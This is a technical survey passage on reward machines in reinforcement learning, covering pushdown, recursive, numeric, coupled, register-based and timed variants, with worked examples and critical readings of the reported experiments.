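### LetterEnv with a stack

In LetterEnv, the letter grid from the work on counting automata, the agent must observe C as often as it observed A. Varricchione and colleagues used a version in which the first cell changes from A to B with probability 1/2 each time the agent observes A. Of the four agents they compared first, the top-1 agent with plain Q-learning and the counting agent with Counterfactual Q-Learning learned the task. The full-stack agent and the counting agent with plain Q-learning did not, although their rewards began to rise towards the end of training.

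The two unsuccessful agents had to learn a separate value for every count. More than five As occur in only one episode in 32, so these agents rarely encountered high counts. The top-1 agent sees only whether the stack still holds a symbol for an unmatched A. The best move is the same for every positive count, so what it learns at one applies to the rest. Counterfactual Q-Learning also learns separate values for each count, but updates them together.

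The conference version by Varricchione and colleagues added two agents with counterfactual updates, a top-1 agent and a full-stack agent. Both learned faster than the original four. The task can therefore be learned with the whole stack in view, and the original full-stack agent failed because of its learning method and the limited training time.

These results don't show that stacks are better than counters. With only one kind of symbol above the bottom marker, the top of the stack gives the same information as a counter's zero test. A counting agent whose policy used only the zero test would have an equally small table and should learn just as quickly.

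### Retracing routes through mazes

The treasure task is a better test of the stack because the order of the symbols matters. Varricchione and colleagues trained the same six types of agent in mazes of three sizes. An episode ended when the agent reached a limit on either steps or real time.

| Agent | 5 × 5 | 10 × 10 | 20 × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| top-1, Q-learning | learned | learned | learned |
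| full stack, Q-learning | learned | failed | failed |
| top-1 or full stack, counterfactual updates | learned | timed out | timed out |
| counters, Q-learning | learned | failed | failed |
| counters, Counterfactual Q-Learning | failed | failed | failed |

The counting automaton stored the route as a number in base 4, with up, down, left and right as the digits 0 to 3. At step i it added the digit times 4ⁱ by repeatedly adding 4. A move to the right at step 10 would add 3,145,728, which takes 786,432 transitions. A better encoding could reduce this number somewhat, but the result for reversed strings shows that no encoding can avoid exponential growth.

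Because of the time limit, the table shows that counterfactual updates were too slow in the larger mazes, but not how much experience the agents would have needed without the limit. Showing the policy only the top symbol didn't solve the speed problem, presumably because the algorithm must still go through complete stacks to know what lies beneath a popped symbol.

In a harder version, the agent first finds a safe location and then makes several trips from there to find treasures. It has to retrace each trip and, at the end, its original route back to the start. The original route stays at the bottom of the stack while the machine pushes and pops the later trips above it. With plain Q-learning, the top-1 agent learned this task in both the 10 × 10 and the 20 × 20 maze, but the full-stack agent learned it in neither.

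### Deliveries and moving balls

In DeliverWorld, a 20 × 20 grid, the stack holds a random sequence of location types, such as "shopping mall" and "clothing store". There can be several locations of each type, and the agent chooses which one to visit. Seeing more than the top symbol can help, because the best mall may be the one closest to a clothing store.

Varricchione and colleagues first trained and tested agents on eight deliveries. Agents with counterfactual updates learned fastest, whether they saw one symbol, two symbols or the whole stack. The stack can take at most nine forms as a list of eight deliveries empties, so there were far fewer updates than in the mazes. The hierarchical agents came next, and of these the top-2 agent learned faster than the top-1. With plain Q-learning, only the top-1 agent completed the task consistently, while the full-stack agent's reward stayed at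 −1.

They then trained top-1 and top-2 agents on four deliveries and tested them on eight. The agents with counterfactual updates and the hierarchical agents learned to complete the longer task. A top-k policy can do this because its table doesn't depend on how many symbols lie further down the stack. A full-stack policy's table would have no learned values for stacks taller than those in training.

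The last domain, WaterWorld, has continuous positions. The agent touches eight balls numbered 2 to 9, and the machine pushes "even" or "odd" onto the stack for each. The agent then has to touch ball 0 or ball 1 according to the top symbol, until the stack is empty. Three agents used Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard algorithm for training neural-network policies. One used the machine and saw the top symbol. The other two had no machine, but one of them had a recurrent neural network, which can learn to remember earlier inputs.

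On the 17 × 17 map, the agent with the machine learned the task very quickly, while the recurrent agent improved but remained unreliable. On the 20 × 20 map, only the agent with the machine learned the task, and it succeeded consistently from the 20th training episode. Varricchione and colleagues also tried counterfactual updates with a different algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, but training didn't finish within the server's time limit.

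The WaterWorld result shows the value of giving the agent a correct memory, but it doesn't show that the memory has to be a stack. There are at most 511 strings of up to eight parities, so an ordinary reward machine with about a thousand states could also describe the task. However, a policy using that machine would have to learn what to do in each state. With a stack, the designer can easily show the policy only the top, which is the part of the memory it needs next, while numbered states would hide that structure.

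### Recursive Markov decision processes

The stack of a pushdown reward machine affects only the rewards, not the environment's behavior. *Recursive Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2022) puts the stack into the environment model. A *recursive Markov decision process* is a collection of components that can call one another, or themselves, like procedures in a program. Each component has entries and exits. A call pushes a return address onto the stack, and when the called component reaches an exit, the process pops the address and continues from there. A component with several exits can pass information back to its caller, for example by using one exit for success and another for failure.

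In the cloud-computing example, the agent can run a task whole at a cost of 8 or split it into three subtasks. For each subtask, it can use a fast server that costs 1 and crashes with probability 0.4, or a reliable one that costs 1.5. A job on the reliable server is interrupted with probability 0.3. The interrupt routine can itself be interrupted, so the number of unfinished calls on the stack has no limit.

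#### Recursive Q-learning

The learning algorithm relies on the fact that the agent doesn't need to know the stack itself. It only needs to know how much reward to expect after leaving the current component by each exit. Hahn and colleagues collect these expected rewards in a vector v and learn values Q(s, v, a) with the rule

Q(s, v, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, v, a) + α · target

There is no discounting, and the target depends on the kind of step:

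- For an ordinary step, the target is r + maxₐ′ Q(s′, v, a′).
- For a call, the algorithm first estimates the value of continuing from each exit of the called component. It subtracts the smallest of these values, m, from all of them to get a new vector v′. The target is r + m + maxₐ′ Q(s′, v′, a′). The algorithm then stores v on a stack and continues with v′.
- For a return through exit k, the target is r + v(k), and the algorithm takes the caller's vector back from the stack.

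If the two exits of a component are worth 7 and 4, then m = 4 and v′ = (3, 0). Exits worth 107 and 104 give the same v′, because the agent should behave the same way in both cases. A top-k policy ignores the lower part of the stack, whereas v summarises everything about it that affects the best action. But v contains real numbers, so a table can store only rounded versions of it. For larger problems, Hahn and colleagues use a neural network.

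#### When it converges

All the guarantees assume that the process ends after a finite expected number of steps, whatever the agent does. Hahn and colleagues prove convergence in two cases, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state. In the first, the environment is deterministic and the learning rate is 1. In the second, transitions can be random, but every component has only one exit and the learning rate decreases in the usual way.

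When a component has a single exit, the best policy inside it doesn't depend on the stack. The agent will leave by the same exit whatever it does, so it should collect as much reward as possible inside. A designer can check for this condition by looking at the model, but it rarely holds for pushdown reward machines. To express the maze task this way, a component would have to pass the agent's cell to its caller, which requires an exit for each possible cell.

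There is no convergence guarantee for random environments with several exits. Hahn and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always decide whether some policy earns more than a given amount. If certain bounds on the process are known, an algorithm can still approximate the best value to any chosen accuracy, but not necessarily in a reasonable time.

#### Context-free reward machines

Three years before the pushdown paper, Hahn and colleagues suggested that recursive models could serve as context-free reward machines. Their example is an agent that must reach a target without running out of battery. Each step at a charging station adds one unit of charge, and each action uses one. Charging corresponds to a call and discharging to a return, so the stack height is the battery level. This task needs only one kind of stack symbol, so a single counter would be enough. Varricchione and colleagues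 note that Hahn and colleagues gave no formal argument for the suggestion, and they leave the exact relationship between the two models to future work.

Hahn and colleagues tested the idea in a 3 × 3 grid, where the agent had to reach the central cell by a sequence of moves that formed an even-length palindrome. It received 50 for success, −5 for a move that made success impossible and −1 for every other step. Over ten runs, the neural-network version of recursive Q-learning found an optimal policy, while an ordinary deep Q-network that treated calls and returns as normal transitions did not. In the cloud-computing task, the tabular version learned to use the reliable server, for an expected total of −5.34, while plain Q-learning kept fluctuating around a worse policy.

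The palindrome task goes slightly beyond deterministic context-free languages, because a machine that reads the moves one by one can't detect the middle. Hahn and colleagues added an action for the agent to mark it. In the maze, the treasure marks the corresponding point, where the machine stops pushing and starts popping.

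## Numeric and coupled reward machines, which track quantities with finite ranges

Unlike counting reward automata and pushdown reward machines, numeric reward machines keep every quantity within a finite range, so an ordinary reward machine can always describe the same task. They are meant to give the agent more frequent rewards or the designer a shorter description. Levina, Pappas and colleagues at Linköping University and Ericsson Research developed them in two papers that use the name for different things. *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024) bases rewards on the agent's distance from a target, while *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (2025) uses numeric variables to count unfinished subtasks.

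### Distance as a numeric feature

The 2024 paper uses the Craft domain, a grid without obstacles where the agent has to visit objects of types a, b and c in that order. An ordinary reward machine for this task has three non-terminal states, one for each object the agent may be looking for. The paper compares three versions, which have the same states and differ in their rewards:

- The *Boolean* machine gives a reward of 1 for reaching c and 0 otherwise.
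- The *numeric–Boolean* machine has two propositions for each object. For a, they are ↓d_a (the distance to a has just decreased) and d_a = 0 (the agent has reached a). It gives a small reward r for each move closer and a larger reward R at the end.
- The *numeric* machine gives a reward of −d_a after each move until the agent reaches a, then −d_b and −d_c in the same way.

Suppose the agent starts two cells to the left of a, b is one cell to the right of a, and c is two cells above b. On its way to a, the agent makes one mistake and corrects it:

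| Move | Distance to current target | Machine state | Boolean | Numeric–Boolean | Numeric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 1 | u₀ | 0 | r | −1 |
| up | 2 | u₀ | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| down | 1 | u₀ | 0 | r | −1 |
| right | 0 | u₀ → u₁ | 0 | r | 0 |
| right | 0 | u₁ → u₂ | 0 | r | 0 |
| up | 1 | u₂ | 0 | r | −1 |
| up | 0 | u₂ → t | 1 | R | 0 |

(The table follows Levina and colleagues' diagram, where reaching a or b earns r. According to their text, every arrival earns R.)

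The Boolean machine gives no reward until the last move, whereas the other two distinguish good moves from bad ones from the start. Neither of these two needs a new kind of automaton, because a labelling function takes the whole environment transition as input and can already indicate that a distance has decreased, and a general reward machine can already output −d_a. The designer does have to add a way to measure the distance to each object, which usually requires knowing where the objects are.

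### When the signal misleads the agent

With the Boolean machine, a path of T moves has a return of γ^(T−1), so the shortest path is always best when γ is below 1. The numeric–Boolean machine can make a longer path more attractive, because a step away from the target and back earns another r. For a single target, Levina and colleagues prove that the detour doesn't pay if

r < R (1 − γ²)/γ

With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, r must be below about 0.21.

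Two targets of the same type in opposite corners of the grid require a stricter limit on r. Every move then brings the agent closer to one of them and earns r, even if the agent only walks back and forth. Walking back and forth forever gives a discounted return of r/(1 − γ), so the agent finishes the task only if r < R(1 − γ), which is 0.1 in the example. At r = 0.15, the agent would take the shortest path on a map with one target but would never finish on the map with two.

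The numeric machine guarantees a shortest path to a single target for any γ below 1, but it failed on longer tasks. For a-b and a-b-c, the agent found a shortest path only after Levina and colleagues raised the final reward from 0 to 10,000 and 100,000 respectively. They leave the reason to future work, but a short calculation suggests that reaching a subgoal lowers the agent's return because it replaces a small distance penalty with a large one. Suppose b is 20 moves from a and γ = 0.9. An agent next to a that steps onto it receives 0, then −19, −18 and so on along the way to b, for a discounted total of about −101. If it instead keeps stepping away from a and back, its rewards alternate between −2 and −1, for a discounted total of about −15.

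A final reward of about 700 would be enough to make the agent continue in this example. But discounting reduces the reward's value by nine tenths for every 22 moves needed to reach it, so longer tasks would need much larger final rewards. This fits the increase from 10,000 to 100,000.

### Tests in the Craft domain

Levina and colleagues tested the three machines on 41 × 41 grids with one or two objects of each type. They generated ten random maps for each setup and ran each algorithm six times per map. The baselines were Boolean machines with either the hierarchical method or counterfactual updates and automatic reward shaping. Both numeric variants learned faster than the baselines, and their lead grew from task a to task a-b-c. The numeric–Boolean machine, with r = 0.1 and R = 1000, led to shortest paths in every task. It learned faster than the numeric machine on maps with one object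 of each type, but the numeric machine did at least as well on maps with two.

The hierarchical method again settled on suboptimal policies. On one map, the nearest a was 20 moves away, and the shortest route through it to b and c took 40 moves. Another a was 21 moves away, but the shortest route through that one took 32. The sub-policy for reaching a chose the nearer one, which made the whole route eight moves longer.

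The comparison with the Boolean baselines is somewhat unequal, because only the numeric agents received information about distance. Reward shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward for a potential function Φ, which provably never changes the optimal policies. In the baseline, the potential depended only on the machine state, so every move that left the machine in the same state earned the same additional reward, whichever direction the agent went. A potential that also depended on distance could have given a signal at every step without the risk of endless detours, but the paper has no such baseline.

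The grids also suit distance rewards unusually well. They have no obstacles, so the distance in rows and columns equals the number of moves the agent needs. If a wall were in the way, the agent might have to move away from an object to reach it, and the distance reward would penalize the correct move. Levina and colleagues leave obstacles to future work.

### Unfolding a count of subtasks

The 2025 paper instead uses numeric variables for tasks whose parts can be done in any order. Its main example is Delivery, a grid where the agent must bring N boxes to a station. The agent picks up a box by entering its cell and can carry only one at a time. The variable w counts the boxes it has not yet collected.

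The numeric machine doesn't read w itself. It reads one of three symbols that describe how w has changed since the last step:

- *Decreased* means that w has gone down but is still above its lower bound, which is 0 here.
- *Finished* means that w is at its lower bound.
- *Unchanged* covers every other case. Despite the name used here, this includes an increase, so the machine could not track a task in which the agent might put a box back.

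Two non-terminal states are enough for any number of boxes. In u₀ the agent is looking for a box, and in u₁ it is carrying one. When it reaches the station, the machine returns to u₀ if the symbol is *unchanged* and ends the task if it is *finished*. Here is a run with two boxes:

| Event | Symbol | Numeric machine | Boxes left to collect | What the agent must do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| collects box 2 | decreased | u₀ → u₁ | {1} | go to the station |
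| reaches station | unchanged | u₁ → u₀ | {1} | fetch box 1 |
| collects box 1 | finished | u₀ → u₁ | {} | go to the station |
| reaches station | finished | u₁ → t | {} | nothing |

The agent can't learn well from this machine directly. It is in u₀ both at the start and after the first delivery, but the best move from the same cell may differ because one of the boxes has gone. Updates from one stage would overwrite what the agent had learned at the other. Levina and colleagues therefore translate the machine into an ordinary one before learning starts. The translation algorithm follows each transition for every possible value of the variable and creates a new state for each stage of the task. This only works if the variable has finitely many values, since otherwise the algorithm would never finish. Continuous quantities are excluded for the same reason. (Registers that hold real values,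 as in some task monitors, avoid unfolding altogether.)

For two boxes, the unfolded machine has seven non-terminal states: the start, two for carrying the first box, two for looking for the second, and two for carrying the second. A machine that only kept count would need four, or 2N for N boxes, but this one must also record which boxes remain so that the agent can go to the right cells.

### Why unordered tasks need so many states

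The machine from the first section for collecting items in any order has one state for each subset of collected items, or 1,024 states for ten items. No smaller ordinary reward machine would work. Given two different subsets, at least one of them, X, contains an item that the other, Y, lacks. An agent that collects every item not in X finishes the task if it started from X, but not if it started from Y. The machine must give a reward only in the first case, so it needs a different state for each subset.

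The unfolded machine for Delivery is even larger because it tracks the order in which the boxes are collected. After both boxes have been collected, it has one state for "box 1, then box 2" and another for "box 2, then box 1", although the agent only has to go to the station in either case. An *agenda reward machine* merges such states. It labels each state with ⟨d, T, x⟩, where d is the number of transitions from the start, T is the agenda (the set of subtasks that remain), and x is the current objective, and it combines states that have the same label. Standard algorithms for minimising finite automata would also merge these states, but only after the larger machine had been built.

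If x is the whole agenda, the agent may do any of several subtasks next. A *coupled reward machine* splits such a state into one state for each subtask. With two boxes, the initial state becomes ⟨0, {1, 2}, 1⟩ and ⟨0, {1, 2}, 2⟩, and the agent is in both at once until it picks up a box. Splitting gives each state a single objective but makes the machine even larger.

The table gives the number of non-terminal states for Delivery. The second column assumes that the unfolding keeps every order separate for larger N, as it does for two boxes.

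| Boxes | Unfolded machine | Agenda machine | Coupled machine | Different objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| 5 | 531 | 62 | 111 | 6 |
| 8 | 178,881 | 510 | 1,279 | 9 |
| 10 | 16,099,401 | 2,046 | 6,143 | 11 |

The split is useful because many states share an objective, such as "go to box 3" (last column), and the agent can reuse what it has learned about that objective in all of them.

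### Q-learning with coupled reward machines

The learning algorithm has two levels. At the lower level it keeps one Q-table per objective, which makes N + 1 tables in Delivery, one for each box and one for the station. At the higher level it stores a number η for each machine state, the fewest steps the agent has ever needed to finish the task from there. An episode goes as follows:

1. Among the coupled states, choose the subtask with the smallest η. If η is 12 for box 1 and 10 for box 2, the agent goes for box 2. Occasionally, it chooses at random instead, with a preference for options it has not yet tried.
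2. After each move, update the Q-tables for *all* subtasks in the current coupled states. A move towards box 2 thus also provides information about reaching box 1.
3. When the agent completes a subtask, store that last move until the end of the episode.
4. Once the episode length K is known, use the stored moves to update the Q-tables with a final reward R(K). The algorithm skips this step if the agent was exploring orders at random.

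If ordinary moves give no reward, R(K) is 1 when the episode is as short as the best one so far, and γ^(ΔK+1) when it is ΔK steps longer. A parameter sets a lower limit on the reward, so long episodes still receive some.

R(K) depends on the length of the whole episode because the fastest way to complete one subtask may be a bad start for the next. Suppose the agent can touch a ball in 5 steps but end up moving in the wrong direction, or touch it in 6 steps and be well placed for the next ball. With a fixed reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, the two options are worth 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66 and 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so the agent chooses the faster one. If the faster option makes the episode three steps longer, R(K) reduces its reward to 0.66 and its value to about 0.43, so the agent chooses the slower one.

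Levina and colleagues derive this formula so that the agent always prefers the best complete solution, but they assume that choosing the faster subtask lengthens the episode by at least as many steps as the subtask saves, which need not be true. Suppose the fast option takes 5 steps, the slow one takes 8, and choosing the fast one makes the whole episode only one step longer. The fast option's value is then about 0.53 and the slow one's about 0.48, so the agent prefers the worse solution. The formula therefore corrects large mistakes more reliably than small ones.

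The approach also depends on a deterministic environment. With random outcomes, η would record the luckiest episode and could permanently favour a risky order. Levina and colleagues plan to replace η with the expected number of steps.

The number of values still grows exponentially, since η needs an entry for every state of the coupled machine, but each state adds far fewer values. With ten boxes in a 10 × 10 grid and four actions, Q-learning on the agenda machine needs 818,400 values, while the two-level algorithm needs 4,400 Q-values and 6,143 values of η.

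### Deliveries, coffee and moving balls

Levina and colleagues compared their algorithm with plain Q-learning and with counterfactual updates, each on both Boolean and agenda machines. They limited every run to a million steps and 40 hours, and reported the median of ten runs.

| Domain | Task | Number of subtasks | Fastest to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery, 10 × 10 grid | bring boxes to a station | 2 to 8 | coupled machine |
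| Office, grid with walls and decorations | deliver coffee to several offices | 2 to 6 | coupled machine |
| Water, continuous positions and speeds | touch balls of given colours | 2 to 5 | coupled machine |

In Delivery, the Boolean machines ran out of memory with more than five boxes. Agenda machines also made counterfactual updates more effective. Normally the machine state has no effect on the environment, but here a collected box disappears from the grid. A later visit to its cell produces no label, so updating a state in which the box should still be present would teach the agent that the cell is worthless. The baselines therefore updated only states that the agent could still reach, and the agenda labels identify more of them. In Office, where nothing disappears, the agent learned about equally fast with Boolean and agenda machines.

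As the number of subtasks increased, the time needed for a million steps grew exponentially with counterfactual updates but only linearly with the coupled machine. This is the coupled machine's clearest benefit, since it follows directly from updating one table per objective instead of one per machine state.

The learning curves are harder to interpret. The baselines received a reward only at the end of the whole task, while the new algorithm was also rewarded for each subtask, so part of its lead may come from more frequent rewards. The experiments also omit the closest competitor, the hierarchical method for reward machines, which also learns sub-policies. The reported learning rate for the grids is 10⁻⁵. If the agent spread a million steps evenly over 100 cells and four actions, each estimate would move only about 2.5% of the way to a fixed target. Unless it is a misprint, such a low rate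 would particularly hurt methods that must pass a distant reward back through many machine states.

Delivery is also a weak test of whether the agent can find the best order. Since the agent returns to the station after every box, each box after the first adds a round trip whose length doesn't depend on when the agent fetches it. With eight boxes there are 40,320 orders, but the length of the route depends only on which box comes first.

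Water is a harder test of the choice of order and the final reward R(K), because the way the agent touches one ball affects how quickly it can reach the next. Levina and colleagues used neural networks there and averaged the results over three maps. When they replaced R(K) with a fixed reward of 1 per subtask, the agent learned about as quickly but settled on worse policies.

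## Registers and clocks in task monitors, runtime monitors and timed reward machines

Unfolding a numeric reward machine into an ordinary one works only if its variables have finitely many values. A robot's remaining fuel and the time since its last delivery can take any real value, and a number the agent reads in the environment may have no upper limit. Task monitors, reward machines built from the Runtime Monitoring Language, and timed reward machines therefore keep such values in the configuration while the agent learns.

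### Task monitors and graded success

Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, let the user describe a robot's task as a formula. They first presented the language in 2019, a year after reward machines appeared. It can require the robot to achieve a condition, to ensure that a condition holds throughout, to do one task after another, or to do either of two tasks. For example, this formula sends a robot to point q and then to point p, without entering an obstacle O or running out of fuel:

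achieve (reach q; reach p) ensuring (avoid O ∧ fuel > 0)

Their tool, SPECTRL, compiles the formula into a *task monitor*, an automaton with a finite set of registers that each hold a real number. The guard on a transition can refer to the environment state and the registers, and every transition has a rule for updating the registers. The monitor for this task has four registers:

- x₁ stores 1 minus the robot's distance from q at the moment when the monitor counts q as reached. The distance must be below 1, so the stored value is positive.
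- x₂ stores the same quantity for p.
- x₃ stores the smallest distance from the obstacle so far. It starts at infinity, and each step replaces it with the current distance if that is smaller.
- x₄ stores the lowest fuel level so far, in the same way.

The final reward is the smallest of the four values. In the run below, u₀ is the machine state before q. The monitor reaches u₂ after checking that all conditions have held so far, and u₃ is the final state.

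| Moment | Machine state | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | u₀ | 0 | 0 | ∞ | ∞ |
| 0.4 from the obstacle, fuel 5 | u₀ | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 5 |
| 0.3 from q, fuel 4 | u₀ → u₁ | 0.7 | 0 | 0.4 | 4 |
| leaving q, fuel 3.8 | u₁ → u₂ | 0.7 | 0 | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| 0.2 from p, fuel 1.5 | u₂ → u₃ | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

The reward is 0.4 because the robot's narrowest margin was its distance from the obstacle. If it had driven through the obstacle, x₃ would have fallen to 0 permanently and the monitor could not have left u₁. Because fuel starts at 7 in the experiments and x₁ and x₂ can't exceed 1, fuel affects the reward only when the tank is nearly empty.

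The policy's actions also include choosing when the monitor moves to another state. A robot 0.9 from q could count the point as reached immediately and store 0.1, or continue to within 0.2 and store 0.8. The policy must therefore observe the environment state, the machine state and all the registers. No table can list every combination of real values, so SPECTRL trains a small neural network for each machine state. In the robot tasks, the four registers increase each network's input from three numbers to seven.

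#### Partial credit for unfinished runs

The rule so far gives no useful signal to a robot that never reaches p. SPECTRL therefore gives a run that ends in a non-final machine state u the reward

max α + 2C (d_u − D) + c

Here α measures how close the monitor came to leaving u, and the maximum covers all steps since it entered u. For a transition that requires the robot to reach p, α is 1 minus the distance to p. d_u is the length of the longest path from the initial machine state to u, and D is the largest such length in the monitor. C is an upper bound on the absolute value of α, and c is lower than any reward for a run that reaches the final state.

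Suppose C = 10 and c = −10, and the longest path has three transitions. A robot that never gets closer to q than 3 units receives a reward of −2 − 60 − 10 = −72. One that reaches u₂ and gets within 4 units of p receives −3 − 20 − 10 = −33. Reaching a later stage therefore always counts for at least as much as getting closer within an earlier one, and every run that reaches the final state receives more than −10.

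Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that partial credit never reverses the order of two runs, which preserves the optimal policy in deterministic environments. In random environments the agent compares averages over runs, so the optimal policy can change even when the order of single runs is preserved.

Even without partial credit, a graded reward can favour a policy that succeeds less often. Suppose one policy always succeeds with a margin of 0.1. Another succeeds nine times in ten with a margin of 0.8, and otherwise reaches p with its fuel 0.1 below zero. The second policy earns 0.71 on average and the first only 0.1, although the stated aim is to maximise the probability of success.

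#### Results for task monitors

The main experiments used a simulated robot on a plane, with noisy movement and 40 steps per episode. Jothimurugan and colleagues wrote seven specifications, from reaching one point to visiting five points in order, all with an obstacle to avoid. SPECTRL approached a success rate of 100% in every run on the five simpler tasks and in four of five runs on the other two. (The plotted curves leave out the best and the worst of the five runs.)

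One baseline used the graded value of the formula as its reward but had no monitor. It did about as well as SPECTRL on some short tasks but poorly on sequences of three or more points, because its policy could not observe which points the robot had already visited. SPECTRL without partial credit also struggled with long sequences, because it learned nothing until a random policy happened to reach a final state.

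The baseline's failure shows that the agent needs memory, but not that it needs registers. All four constructs keep the set of successful runs regular, so an ordinary reward machine with a proposition for each condition could check any formula in this language. The monitor uses its registers to grade runs, which doesn't extend the range of tasks it can express.

### Reward machines from the Runtime Monitoring Language

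Runtime monitors check whether a running program obeys a specification, and the Runtime Monitoring Language (RML) is a language for writing such specifications. In *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli use RML monitors as reward machines. These monitors read events that can carry values, such as a move with direction "north" and distance 3. A specification can store the distance in a variable and later require a move of the same distance south, so the stored value determines what the agent has to do next.

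Their main test is a version of LetterEnv in which the first cell shows a number N. The agent must observe this number once, then B, then C, and then D exactly N times. In slightly simplified notation, and leaving out the parts that skip blank cells, the specification is

Main = { let n; a(n) b c D(n) }

D(n) = if n > 0 then d D(n − 1), else finished

After each event, the monitor rewrites the specification as a formula for what remains to be done. That formula is the machine state, so the stored value is part of it. With N = 2, a run goes as follows:

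| Event | Machine state afterwards | Verdict | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a(2) | b c D(2) | currently false | 10 |
| b | c D(2) | currently false | 10 |
| c | D(2) | currently false | 10 |
| d | D(1) | currently false | 10 |
| d | finished | currently true | 110 |

"Currently false" means the run doesn't yet satisfy the specification but still could. A letter out of order makes the verdict "false", which ends the task with a penalty of 40. Success earns 100, and each change of machine state earns 10. The table leaves out a further reward of 2, which the agent receives whenever it encounters a new pair of environment state and machine state.

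The bonus of 10 is harmless here because N fixes the number of changes. If the agent chose N, it could collect more bonuses by counting higher, whether or not the designer wanted that.

The policy must observe the environment state and the remaining formula. With N up to 10, the simplified specification has 31 non-terminal formulas, so a table needs 31 entries for each pair of environment state and action. If N has no limit, there are infinitely many formulas and tabular Q-learning loses its convergence guarantee. A neural network could take n as a numeric input, but that wouldn't restore the guarantee.

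#### Comparison with counting reward automata

Donnelly and colleagues ran each method 20 times for every N from 1 to 10. Up to N = 3, the RML machine's learning speed was between those of plain Q-Learning and Counterfactual Q-Learning on a counting reward automaton. Above 3, both methods using the counting automaton failed, while the RML machine learned the task at every N tested.

The counting methods failed because Donnelly and colleagues had built their automata only for numbers up to 3. A counting automaton needs a separate transition for each number that the first cell can show, and these automata had no transition for an event such as "A with value 7". Seven more transitions would have covered the rest of the experiment. The result is therefore evidence about how much work it takes to specify a task with each method. A counting automaton needs more transitions as the range of inputs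 grows, while a single RML variable handles any number.

The learning speeds are also hard to compare because the two kinds of machine used different rewards. The RML machine gave ten times as much for success as for a step of progress, while the counting automaton gave 1 for every step of progress, including the last. The advantage of Counterfactual Q-Learning is easier to explain, because the RML machine was used without counterfactual updates. Donnelly and colleagues propose adding them in future work.

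Donnelly and colleagues also compare the size of specifications for a conditional task. The agent observes A some number N of times and then B. It must then go to C if N is below a constant M and to D otherwise. The RML specification contains one comparison with M, whatever the value of M. They argue that a counting automaton needs about M branches, because its guards can only test whether a counter is zero.

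A counting automaton can avoid the branches by counting down. It adds M − 1 to a counter at the first A and subtracts 1 at each later A until the counter reaches zero. When B occurs, the counter is zero if and only if N is at least M. Four non-terminal states and one counter are enough for every M, so the comparison overstates RML's advantage, although the RML version is easier to read.

#### Hiding the machine state

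An earlier framework, RMLGym, also computed rewards with RML monitors but did not show the agent the monitor's state. Donnelly and colleagues compared the two approaches over 1,000 training episodes with N fixed at 1. The RMLGym agent failed to learn the task reliably, even after they had tuned its learning settings.

They also trained an agent with an RML machine but without the bonus for each change of machine state. It still learned the task and was slightly quicker to reach a policy that always succeeded, although the agent with the bonus had generally learned faster until then. RMLGym's problem was therefore the hidden machine state, not the lack of intermediate rewards. At N = 1 the task is an ordinary sequence of four letters, and an agent with an ordinary reward machine would have the same advantage.

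### Timed reward machines

Deadlines need a quantity that grows as time passes, but counters and stored numbers change only when an event occurs. *About Time* (Majumdar, Raha and colleagues, 2025) adds clocks to reward machines, following the theory of timed automata. All clocks start at zero and advance at the same rate. A transition can *reset* some of them to zero, so a clock can measure the time since a particular event. A *clock guard* compares a clock with a whole number, as in x > 1 or y ≤ 14, and a transition can occur only if its label matches and its clock guard is true.

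The agent chooses a pair ⟨d, a⟩, which means waiting d time units and then taking action a. The action lasts one unit, so every clock advances by d + 1. The machine gives a reward for each transition, and it can also penalize waiting at a rate that depends on the machine state and the environment state.

#### A taxi with a deadline

The running example is a taxi in a grid that must collect a passenger within 14 units of time and then drive to a destination. The designer also wants it to drive slowly because of heavy traffic. In the diagram by Majumdar and colleagues, clock y measures the total time and clock x the time since the last move. A move costs 10 if x > 1 and 50 if x ≤ 1, and it resets x in both cases. Waiting costs 30 per unit of time. A pickup earns 500 if y ≤ 14, and a delivery earns 800. The table shows a run up to the pickup, without discounting and with the clock values at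 the moment of each transition:

| Action | x | y | Clock guard | Cost of waiting | Transition reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait 1, drive | 2 | 2 | x > 1 | −30 | −10 |
| drive at once | 1 | 3 | x ≤ 1 | 0 | −50 |
| wait 0.1, drive | 1.1 | 4.1 | x > 1 | −3 | −10 |
| pick up at once | 1 | 5.1 | y ≤ 14 | 0 | 500 |

The third action is possible only in *real time*, where a delay can be any non-negative real number. In *digital time*, delays are whole numbers, so a slow move has a minimum total cost of 40.

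Suppose the passenger is eight moves away. A digital taxi that waits before every move needs 17 units of time, including the pickup, and misses the deadline. To arrive on time, it can wait before only five of the moves, which takes exactly 14 units with the pickup and costs 350. A real-time taxi can wait just 0.01 units before each move, which costs 82.4 in total and leaves almost five units to spare.

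That taxi satisfies the guard x > 1 but hardly slows down, which the designer surely did not intend. The guard x ≥ 2 would force a real delay in both versions.

The example also shows why an optimal policy may not exist in real time. A wait of 0.001 is better than one of 0.01, and any shorter positive wait is better still, but with no wait the guard x > 1 fails. Majumdar and colleagues prove this with a smaller example, where the return approaches 11.3 as the delay shrinks but falls to −3.7 at a delay of zero. They therefore look for policies that come as close as desired to the best possible return.

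#### Making the clock values finite

For a digital clock, the algorithm only has to treat all values above M as one, where M is the largest number in any guard on that clock, because no guard can distinguish between them. In the taxi example, x has three possible values (0, 1 and more than 1) and y has 16. With 500 environment states and three machine states, including the terminal one, the product process has 500 × 3 × 3 × 16 = 72,000 states.

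Delays need a limit as well, since each one counts as a different action. Majumdar and colleagues show that delays above M never help if waiting always has a cost and the remaining return stays positive. The limit would not be safe for a machine that paid the agent to wait. With it, ordinary Q-learning works on triples of environment state s, machine state u and clock readings v, using the target

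r + γ^(d+1) max Q(s′, u′, v′, d′, a′)

where the maximum covers all pairs of delay d′ and action a′. The exponent d + 1 accounts for the time that has passed.

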